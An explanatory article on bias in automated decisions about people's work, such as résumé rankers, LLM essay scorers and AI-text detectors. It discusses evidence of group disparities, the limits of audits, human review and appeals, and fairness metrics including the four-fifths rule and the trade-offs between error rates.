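# Bias in automated decisions about people's work, and the audits and appeals meant to catch it

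## What kinds of tools judge people's work, and what counts as an audit?

Employers, schools and publishers use software to sort job applications, mark essays, flag writing as machine-made and rate current staff. An automated decision tool is software whose score or label settles, or largely settles, what happens to a person's application or work. A simple keyword filter that rejects applications therefore qualifies, while software that only drafts job adverts or books interviews doesn't, however sophisticated it is.

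Researchers and regulators worry that these tools may disadvantage some groups more than others, and that the person who might have noticed may never have opened the file.

### The tools, and how common they are

The most familiar kind of tool is the résumé ranker, which compares applications with a job description and orders the applicants by fit. Older rankers follow fixed rules. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) describes recruiting systems that treat a college degree as a stand-in for skill and drop anyone with a gap in full-time employment. Of the employers surveyed, 88% agreed that the process screens out qualified high-skill candidates who don't match the job description exactly. Newer rankers use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to compare meaning instead of matching words.

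The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, spoke to over 30 employers about hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* show that employers use it before applicants meet a person, mostly for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduates with little on their CVs. Many employers begin with "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the applicant.

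Game and video assessments evaluate people. Applicants play short games or answer psychometric questions, and software scores them for traits the employer wants. Other tools score written interview answers or transcripts of spoken ones, and some use a candidate's language and tone to predict a personality type. One company in the ICO's examples gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 early-career posts and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection on video, but the trade outlet HR Dive reports that some companies with AI interviews collect facial recognition data.

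SHRM, the US-based association for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. The 27% overstates the share that uses AI to screen people, since SHRM lists writing job postings and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses, along with screening and matching résumés. The figures are also rough, because SHRM did not weight the data and gives the sample as 1,908 people in its findings but 1,722 in its methodology.

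Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools. The research behind that article, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), refers to "hiring algorithms" instead of AI and cites Fuller and colleagues. But Fuller and colleagues surveyed executives in the US, the UK and Germany, and found that more than 90% of their employers used a recruiting management system to filter or rank candidates at the start of hiring. This is ordinary recruiting software, and much of it runs on rules that people wrote. The 90% and 27% figures can both be right, because they count different things. The larger figure still matters for fairness, since such rules can reject people as unequally as any model.

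In schools, an essay scorer marks written work, usually by comparing it with a rubric or with essays that people have already marked, and an AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote the text. The best figures on the use of both come from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. It surveyed about 800 teachers on the 2024–25 school year. A little under half used AI grading tools, which could mean a program that suggests a mark or one that enters it in the gradebook. Of the teachers surveyed, 43% used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them. Fortune (2026) cites the same percentages for public-school teachers of grades six to twelve, and warns that detectors sometimes pass machine text as human and label human text as machine-made.

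Other tools rate people already in a job. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about "algorithmic management", meaning any technology that wholly or partly automates a manager's tasks. In the US 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes these figures to its broad definition, which includes software that only sets shifts or logs hours. Only 35% of firms in the four European countries use tools that evaluate performance, and 14% across all six countries use a tool to sanction poor work. The OECD's list of uses has no separate entry for dismissal, so the 14% is only a loose guide to how often software contributes to dismissals. A study for the European Commission, which Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, found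 that a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make.

### One application, from input to rejection

Bommasani and colleagues describe one hiring tool, a set of games from the vendor pymetrics, in unusual detail. Pymetrics gave them its records. An application moves through the tool like this.

1. The applicant plays 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning, and the software records the play. pymetrics keeps the record and reuses it for any other job the person seeks through the platform over the next 330 days. One bad afternoon can therefore count against an applicant for most of a year. A person could check that the games ran properly and that the applicant was able to operate them, but the process as described has no such step.

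2. A model turns the record into a number between 0 and 1. pymetrics trains a model for each client on the play of at least 50 current employees in the role, set against random profiles from its database, so the number says roughly how much the applicant plays like the people already there. The employer chooses the 50. That is a real human judgement, though it comes before this applicant has applied.

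3. The software compares the number with a threshold, the value at which a tool's output triggers a consequence. Here it is 0.5. Applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 have played almost identically and land on opposite sides, and a recruiter with time to spare could read every case near the line.

4. The score becomes a label, "recommend" or "do not recommend". Some clients see red, yellow and green instead, or five bands. A label of this kind no longer shows whether the applicant missed by a hair or by a mile.

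5. Somebody at the employer acts on the label. This is the last point at which a person could open the file, look at whatever else the applicant sent, and disagree.

An AI-text detector works the same way. It gives an essay a percentage score and flags the essay if the score passes a cut-off. The flag may lead to an accusation of cheating, though the teacher who ran the check could first ask for drafts or talk to the student.

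### How often does nobody look?

The best evidence on the fifth step comes from the ICO. Most employers told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button. Its test is whether a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome weighs the case before the decision takes effect. People who helped to design or configure the scoring model don't satisfy it, because they did that work before the applicant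 applied.

This is good evidence that the practice exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. The employers volunteered, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that its findings come from neither an audit nor an investigation. The report describes many employers as "likely" relying on solely automated decisions.

Survey estimates of how often employers use software to reject job applicants vary widely. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said that they fully automated rejections. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey of hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius. In it, 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said that it screened some people out under rules set by humans. HR Dive reports that 35% of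 companies using AI reject candidates on its recommendations at any stage of hiring, and 39% do so only in the initial stages. These figures appear to come from the Resume.org poll of 1,399 US workers covered in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that only two of 25 US recruiters interviewed by the résumé-builder firm Enhancv had systems that rejected résumés based on content. Williams (2025), in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, adds that the recruiters' experience did not support the popular claim that software rejects 75% of résumés before a person reads them.

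Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. "Rejects on an AI recommendation" includes a manager who clicks through the candidates marked red, but "limited human review" may not, if that manager considers a glance a review. An application can also go unread without being automatically rejected. Enhancv's recruiters said some candidates never reach an interview because of the volume of applications and the timing of submissions.

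Bommasani and colleagues also say they don't know how hiring managers used the labels. They treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, reasonably arguing that nobody can read the 2,404 applications that the average position in their data received. Earlier work they cite, on smaller pools, found that recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. The evidence supports only the claim that some employers reject applicants with no human involvement and that low scorers often get less attention than high scorers. Nobody has measured what share of rejected applicants no person ever considered. The evidence for schools is even thinner, because there are counts of teachers who run a detector but not of teachers who act on its label alone.

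### Different treatment and unequal results

Software can disadvantage a group in two ways, which need different evidence. It can score a person differently because of group membership, for example by rating the same résumé lower under a name common among Black Americans than under a name common among white Americans. It can also apply the same rule to everybody but pass fewer people from one group. The employment-gap filter that Fuller and colleagues describe, for example, will turn away more women if more women than men among the applicants have taken time out to care for children or parents.

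US law uses the term "disparate impact" for a neutral-looking practice that unjustifiably harms a protected group. Some practices with unequal results are justified. A hospital that requires a nursing licence may get such results, but it has an excellent reason for the rule. Unequal results are therefore a reason to ask questions, while a score that drops when only the person's name changes is already hard to defend.

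The distinction also determines which test will find the problem. A paired audit submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name. It is well suited to catching a penalty on names, but it will miss the gap filter because both copies of the résumé contain the same gap.

### Audit, human review and appeal

Employers and regulators often offer "oversight" as the remedy for bias, and the word covers three separate checks. A bias audit compares a tool's results for different groups across many cases. In human review, a person judges one case before the decision takes effect. An appeal comes after the decision, and only if the affected person asks somebody to reconsider it.

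Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, and its tool marks down anyone with a long employment gap. It passes 250 of the men and 150 of the women. An auditor who compares the totals sees selection rates of 50% for men and 30% for women. The women's rate is only 0.6 of the men's, and US guidance calls for scrutiny below 0.8. A manager who reviews one rejected woman's file sees an eighteen-month gap and a low score, as expected under the rule, and has no reason to object. The woman might appeal, but she knows only about her own rejection, not the other 349.

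Suppose transcription software garbles a man's recorded interview answers and he scores badly as a result. A reviewer who plays the recording will catch the mistake in a minute, but the audit will miss it because one wrong rejection changes the men's selection rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

A woman's file might also show a gap in employment because of a mistyped date. A careful reviewer can miss the error because the file is consistent, and the auditor counts her as a single case in the totals. Nobody else knows that she was working the whole time, and an appeal is her only chance to say so.

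An audit can also miss bias if a vendor pools results from many jobs and employers, because the average can hide a gap in one job. This is Bommasani and colleagues' main criticism of how vendors and regulators calculate results. Many of the safeguards that firms list are not audits. Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said that their firm had at least one measure to govern its tools, but the OECD counted guidelines, ethics officers and complaint channels as well as regular software audits, and guidelines were the most common. In the UK, the ICO found that only a few employers regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.

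The checks also depend on one another. As the law firm Blake Morgan explains, UK employers that let software decide alone must tell candidates so and let them contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. These rules don't apply to employers whose managers truly weigh each case. Many employers in the ICO's sample wrongly believed that their managers did this, so they had neither a real review beforehand nor the required safeguards afterwards. Many of them did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, but these offer some help only to applicants who suspect a problem.

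## How can a tool that is never told a person's group score groups differently?

Removing an applicant's name, sex and nationality from a file still leaves clues to them in the rest of it. Career breaks, turns of phrase and the names of colleges differ between groups, so a score that depends on them will differ too. Scores can also differ because of whose past judgements the tool copies, how many examples came from each group, how accurately it measures each group, and where somebody set the cut-off. Automated essay grading is the best place to look for these causes, because researchers can compare the software's marks with those people gave the same essays.

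### Copying past decisions

Scoring software usually learns from examples that people have judged. Each example has a label, such as "hired" or "4 out of 6", and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the people who supplied the labels favoured one group, the model will tend to favour it too, which researchers call label bias.

The best-known case is a résumé tool that Amazon abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had started work in 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés the company had received, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers changed the software to treat those terms as neutral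 but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't mark down other terms linked to women, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

That technology is long out of date, but the mechanism still applies. Pymetrics trains its model on a firm's current staff, so if the firm has mostly hired one kind of person, most of the model's training examples are that kind of person.

Label bias is hard to catch because developers check an essay scorer by reporting how closely it agrees with human markers. If the markers underrate one group's essays, a scorer that copies them will underrate those essays too and still show almost perfect agreement. Any study that treats the human mark as the right answer has this weakness.

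### Clues that stand in for the group

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a person's group without naming it. In written work, the writing itself is a likely proxy. AI-text detectors respond to style, and so do the language models that now score applications and essays.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each in two versions with the same content. One version was in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Between January and March 2026, 19 language models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. On average, they rated the AAVE versions as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, as coming from an educated speaker 69 points less often, and as coming from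 a hireable writer about 31 points less often. Every model showed a drop on all three questions, though the hireability drop was statistically significant in only 14 of the 19.

When Törnberg signalled race through a first name instead, all 19 models rated people with Black-associated names slightly more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily see but not the less visible kind. That is plausible, but the experiment measured the models' answers, not their training. The hireability result also rests on 15 pairs of invented introductions, which are much simpler than real applications.

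How a tool presents texts to the model may also affect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models (2026)* uses pairs of tweets with the same meaning and reports that the bias grows when the model rates the two versions together. This is a concern for any tool that ranks applicants directly against one another.

Spoken answers raise the same problem once software has transcribed them. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes an experiment in which Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score interview transcripts from India and the UK. Swapping details such as gender, caste and region did not close the gap between the two countries' scores, and the researchers attributed the remaining gap to linguistic features. This is weaker evidence than Törnberg's matched pairs because real interviewees also differ in what they say.

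A scorer may be able to pick up a writer's background from an essay. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained XLNet, an older language model, to mark student essays and found differences between demographic groups in its internal states. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o essays on six topics by US students in grades 6 to 12 and asked whether each writer was a native English speaker. GPT-4o gave a definite answer for at least 97% of the essays on every topic and was right about 75% to 87% of the time.

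Those accuracy figures make GPT-4o look better than it was. About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o overall. The essays on distance learning are better evidence, because a quarter of their writers were non-native. On those essays, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native", so it could tell native from non-native writers to some extent.

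Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the essays in a separate session. Where it had labelled the writer's first language correctly, its marks differed from the human marks by about 0.2 points more for non-native writers than for native ones, on a six-point scale. Where it had not, this gap nearly disappeared. An essay full of second-language features is probably both easier to label and harder to mark, which would produce the same pattern even if recognizing the group did not cause the error. The extra error includes marks that were too high as well as too low. GPT-4o rarely guessed the writer's gender, and Yang and colleagues found no strong gender bias.

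### Too few examples, noisy scores and one cut-off

Training lowers a model's average error, so a small group has little effect on the resulting model. In the essays about summer projects that Yang and colleagues studied, 26 of the 875 writers were non-native speakers. A scorer could misjudge all 26 and still score the other 97% of writers correctly.

A group with few examples in the training data isn't always penalized, however. Yang and colleagues report that Schaller and colleagues trained scorers on essays from only the more able or only the less able students. The scorers were less accurate for the students left out, but the study found no bias against them. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li used language models to write essays in the style of under-represented racial groups. Adding these essays to a scorer's training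 data could reduce bias, even though the models were poor at telling a writer's race from an essay.

A tool will often measure a group less accurately if its model had few good examples of that group, or if its transcription software mishears that group's accent more than others. Suppose that two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and 70 in each group can do it. The tool judges everyone in group A correctly, so 70 pass. In group B it misjudges one person in five, at random, so 14 of the 70 capable people fail and 6 of the other 30 pass. Group B ends up with 62 passes to group A's 70, although the groups are equally able.

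Noise can raise a group's pass rate as well as lower it. If only 30 people in each group can do the job, the tool passes all 30 from group A. From group B it passes 24 capable people and 14 others, or 38 in all. Measuring error has led the tool to reject a fifth of the capable people in group B and none in group A. But an auditor who compared pass rates would conclude that the tool disadvantages group A, since 30 is 79% of 38.

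Many real models don't err at random. A model trained to minimize error tends to give a score near the average when a file contains little information. Suppose again that each group has 30 capable people, and that a third of group B's files are so thin that the tool gives them an average score, which is below the cut-off. If thin files are as common among group B's capable people as among the rest of the group, 20 of its capable people pass, against 30 from group A. The tool produces this gap without any information about group membership, because its scores are affected by how much information each file contains.

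The cut-off can then turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in selection rates. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and group B's average is 3 points lower than group A's because of a proxy. A cut-off at group A's average passes 50% of A and 38% of B. A cut-off 20 points higher passes 2.3% of A and 1.1% of B, so B's selection rate is less than half of A's, although the gap in average scores is still 3 points. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 posts, like the one in the ICO's example, has to set a similarly high cut-off. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would even out the rates, but it would mean deliberately treating people differently by group.

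### What happens to a mark when only the style changes

In March 2026, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw published the most direct test of style as a proxy in grading, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They set 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and wrote a good answer to each in standard academic English. They then rewrote every answer in three ways while keeping its content: with grammar errors, in informal language (one algebra answer ends with "boom x = 4"), and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

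Two open models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all 240 answers out of ten. They were instructed not to penalize grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

Both models still did so in the essays. LLaMA took off an average of 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors. Qwen took off 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30. All six deductions were statistically significant. The largest had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 4.25, meaning the average deduction was more than four times the spread of the deductions. LLaMA took about two points off nearly every informal essay.

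Of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming, only Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in mathematics was significant, and one such result in 12 may be chance. Jadhav and colleagues call the difference between subjects a "subjectivity gradient". When an answer is plainly right or wrong, there is little room for slang to affect the mark. With only 20 questions per subject, though, the experiment could have missed smaller penalties.

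The experiment isolates style well, but it doesn't closely resemble classroom grading because the researchers wrote all the answers themselves. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the size of the penalty may be different now. The finding that an explicit instruction failed to remove the penalty is more useful, because a school might well rely on such an instruction.

### First languages and the TOEFL

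In July 2026, Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, adapted Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to essay scoring using 480 marked essays. Gayed then tested it on 12,100 essays written in 2006 and 2007 for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. ETS, which runs the TOEFL, had published only the band that its human raters gave each essay (low, medium or high), so Gayed converted the model's marks into the same bands.

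The model's band matched the raters' for 78% of the essays and was off by two bands only twice. The essay topic made no significant difference, although none of the eight topics had appeared in training. But within every band, essays by native speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than essays by native speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

| First language | Essays that human raters placed in the high band | Model's marks relative to other essays in the same band (standard deviations) | High-band essays that the model also placed high |
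|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 86% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 80% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 79% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 74% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 69% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 71% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 58% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 58% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 59% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 52% |

A shortage of training essays from some groups doesn't explain the pattern. Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than speakers of any other language, but the model marked them low. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of essays, and their marks moved in opposite directions.

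Gayed's answer is that the data can't settle whether this is bias. In the table, the model's scores were most generous for almost exactly those languages whose speakers did best with the human raters. If German speakers write better English on average, their high-band essays probably sit nearer the top of the band than Japanese speakers' essays do, and a perfectly fair scorer would give them higher marks. The same pattern would appear if the model reacted too strongly to sentence structures or typical errors that go with a first language. Telling the two explanations apart would require ETS's original half-point scores or a fresh rating of the essays.

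Gayed points out that a second model shows the same tendency. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) adapted GPT-3.5 to score essays from the same collection and found that, among speakers of four languages, it overrated German speakers most. The tendency is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but this result doesn't help to decide whether good writing or bias explains it.

Whatever the explanation, a German speaker whose essay the raters placed in the high band had an 86% chance that the model would do the same, compared with 52% for a Japanese speaker. If the Japanese speakers' essays do sit just above the cutoff for that band, a small marking error is more likely to push them below it.

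### Earlier scorers made different mistakes

Testing bodies looked for group differences long before language models could mark essays. ETS's older scorer, e-rater, used measurable features such as length, organization, vocabulary and grammar. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared it with human raters on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but essays from mainland China got much higher marks from e-rater than from human raters (3.74 against 3.29 on one of the two essay tasks). Essays from Taiwan showed no such gap, so language alone can't be the reason. The researchers suspected that coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorize long passages of correct but generic prose. Human raters marked such passages down, but e-rater didn't detect them.

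Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, traced such gaps between software and human marks partly to how each marked essays. Human raters seemed to apply rules such as "if this is missing, the mark can't be higher than that", while e-rater added up weighted features. The gaps didn't harm test-takers, because ETS used e-rater only to check a person's mark. If the two marks differed by more than a set amount, a second person marked the essay, and e-rater's mark was never included in the average.

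By 2024 the error had changed direction. In an unpublished analysis covered by The Hechinger Report, the ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. It marked more harshly than human raters, averaging 2.8 out of 6 against their 3.7. White, Black and Hispanic students lost about 0.9 points, and Asian American students about 1.1. One possible reason is that GPT-4o gave only three 6s, where people had given 732. Asian American students had the highest human marks, so they had the most to lose from a scorer that avoids the top of the scale. Marked examples might have made GPT-4o less harsh, but the researchers gave it none.

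American schoolchildren of Asian descent, GRE candidates in mainland China and Japanese speakers taking the TOEFL have little in common as writers. But the results show that a tool's errors depend on what it rewards, so finding no bias in one scorer doesn't mean that another is unbiased.

Several studies found little or no difference between groups. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared the scoring errors of several language models for Asian and non-Asian writers and for older and younger ones. Except for OLMo 2, the models had similar errors across groups, and the errors were closest on argument essays and letters. On commentaries and suggestions, some models showed gaps of up to 5%. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues, in which GPT-4's scoring did not differ significantly by gender or first language. Most of these findings, like most findings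 of group differences, come from models that schools have probably replaced by now.

### When style is what the marker wants

Some of these penalties may be legitimate. The TOEFL tests written English, so its scores should reflect grammar. The same deduction in a history exam would make the mark a worse measure of what the student knows about history. Whether a style penalty counts as bias therefore depends on validity, meaning whether the score measures what it should.

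Jadhav and colleagues told the models that style didn't count, which seems to settle the matter for their experiment. A sceptic could still reply that an essay's argument is harder to separate from its wording than the answer to an equation is, because slang can blur a claim or make a careful point sound careless. The experiment doesn't show whether people given the same instructions would also have taken off a point or more, because the researchers set one human reference mark per question and didn't have people mark each rewritten version. If human markers do the same, the models may have learned the habit from people.

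Telling a model to ignore style might fail because the model may not judge style separately from overall quality. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined 25 small open models as they scored 75 responses from a Taiwanese English test whose marking scheme lists grammar, vocabulary and other criteria separately. The researchers altered the models' internal activity in the direction associated with one criterion and measured the change in score. When a response had bad grammar, altering the "grammar" direction moved the score only slightly more than altering the "vocabulary" direction did, a difference of about 2% of the effect. The criteria seemed to affect the score through something shared, like a general impression of quality, and Huang and colleagues note that human marks may show the same halo effect. If larger models work this way, an instruction may not be able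 to reduce the influence of style alone. This is a guess, because the models studied had at most about 10 billion parameters and no training in following instructions.

In hiring, the objection holds only for some jobs. An employer has good reason to mark down clumsy prose from someone applying to be a copy editor, but not from warehouse applicants asked to describe how they would lift a heavy box. Törnberg's questions differ in a similar way. Professional tone is partly a matter of register, so a model that answers "no" for a text in dialect may be following a convention, even if the convention is unfair. A writer's intelligence has nothing to do with register, yet 16 of the 19 models also rated the dialect version lower on intelligence, by 18 points on average. That drop is much harder to defend than the 77-point drop for professional tone, though it is much smaller.

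## How is unequal treatment measured?

An auditor can compare the share of each group that a tool passes, or how often the tool is wrong about each group. Comparing pass rates requires only the applicants' groups and results. Comparing mistakes also requires knowing who deserved to pass, which employers seldom know because they never see the people they rejected do the job.

### Comparing pass rates

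A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool passes on to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. US guidance known as the four-fifths rule calls for scrutiny when the ratio is below 0.8.

Suppose 300 of 500 applicants from group A pass, and 90 of 200 from group B do. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If six more people from group B had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

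A low ratio can also come about by luck, so auditors often add a two-sample z-test. It compares the gap with the gaps that chance would produce if the tool really passed both groups at the same rate. The best estimate of that common rate, *q*, comes from pooling the groups:

q = (300 + 90) / (500 + 200) = 0.557

With *s* for each group's selection rate and *n* for its number of applicants, the test statistic is:

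z = (s_A − s_B) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The denominator is the typical size of a chance gap, about 0.042 here. The actual gap is 0.15, so z is about 3.6. If the tool had no tendency to favour either group, a z of 1.96 or more in either direction would occur one time in 20, and a z of 3.6 or more about three times in 10,000.

Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is below 0.8 and the z-score of the difference is at least 1.96. The z-score condition excludes gaps that could easily be luck. If 12 of 20 people pass from one group and 9 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 0.75, but z is only 0.95. If 10,000 of 20,000 pass from one group and 9,600 of 20,000 from the other, z is 4.0, but the ratio condition excludes the gap because the ratio is 0.96, a difference few people would call serious.

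The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose an AI-text detector flags 2% of one group's essays and 10% of another's. The second group's essays are five times as likely to be flagged, but the shares that are not flagged are 98% and 90%, a ratio of 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. That rule was made for selecting people and is a poor guide to rare penalties.

### What a low ratio proves

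The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US job-discrimination law, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the regulations (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants atypical.

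Under the Guidelines, the agencies consider a procedure with adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. An employer can validate a procedure by showing that scores predict job performance, that the test contains a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. Evidence that is good enough for a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking people by score. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

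A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out unequal treatment. The agencies normally look first at the whole selection process, and if they find no adverse impact there, they usually do not pursue the separate stages. Suppose that software passes 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.7, and that interviewers then hire one in six of the remaining people from A and one in four from B. The final rates of 10% and 10.5% look balanced, but that does not help the people in group B whom the software rejected. The Guidelines also cover only race, sex and ethnic group, so an employer could follow them and never check for bias by age or disability.

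In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent. It argued that this pushes employers to make decisions by race. It also argued that nearly every hiring process has unequal results for some group, so a gap alone is weak evidence of discrimination. In its view, the person complaining must show that the particular practice caused the gap, and courts should presume that workplace requirements are related to the job. The Guidelines instead require the employer to justify the practice.

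The two sides calculate the ratio the same way but disagree about what should follow from a low one. Christopher Patrick, an attorney quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, pointed out that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations. However, the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that the agency had not yet issued one.

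### Comparing mistakes

An AI-text detector is a simpler example than a hiring tool, because every essay either was or wasn't written by a machine. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags as machine-written. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of machine-written essays that it misses. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged essays that are machine-written.

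People often confuse a detector's false-positive rate with the share of its flags that are wrong, which is one minus its precision. An honest student wants to know the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the detector flags honest work, while a teacher with a flagged essay wants to know the precision, which is the probability that the student cheated.

The three measures depend on one another, which complicates making them all equal across groups, though that seems reasonable to ask for. Suppose there are *N* essays and a share *p*, called the base rate, are machine-written.

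1. The detector catches pN × (1 − FNR) of the machine-written essays.
2. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. There are (1 − p)N human-written essays. Dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

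If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false-positive rate. Suppose a detector of machine-written essays has a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 for both groups, and each group hands in 1,000 essays. In group A 500 are machine-written, and in group B 200 are. The detector catches 400 of them in A and 160 in B. Since four in five flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 100 essays in A and 40 in B. Group A has 500 honest essays, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Group B has 800, so its rate is 5%.

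An honest student in group A is therefore four times as likely to face a false accusation, only because more students in that group cheated. The school can equalize a different pair of measures, but then the third will differ between the groups.

| Measures made equal | False-positive rate, A and B | False-negative rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false-negative rate | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
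| Precision and false-positive rate | 5% and 5% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| Both error rates | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% |

The school could equalize precision and false-positive rates by ignoring three out of four flags in group A, chosen at random. If it wanted equal error rates at 20%, it would have to accept that half of the flagged essays in group B are honest.

### Where the impossibility result came from

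In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studying educational and employment tests found that measures of fairness can conflict (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). The argument became famous in 2016 through COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

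In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived the identity above and used it to show that both sides could be correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. When base rates differ that much, a score with equal precision for both groups must have different error rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing the false-positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant a false-negative rate of around 70% for Black defendants, and suggested that letting precision differ may be better in at least some cases.

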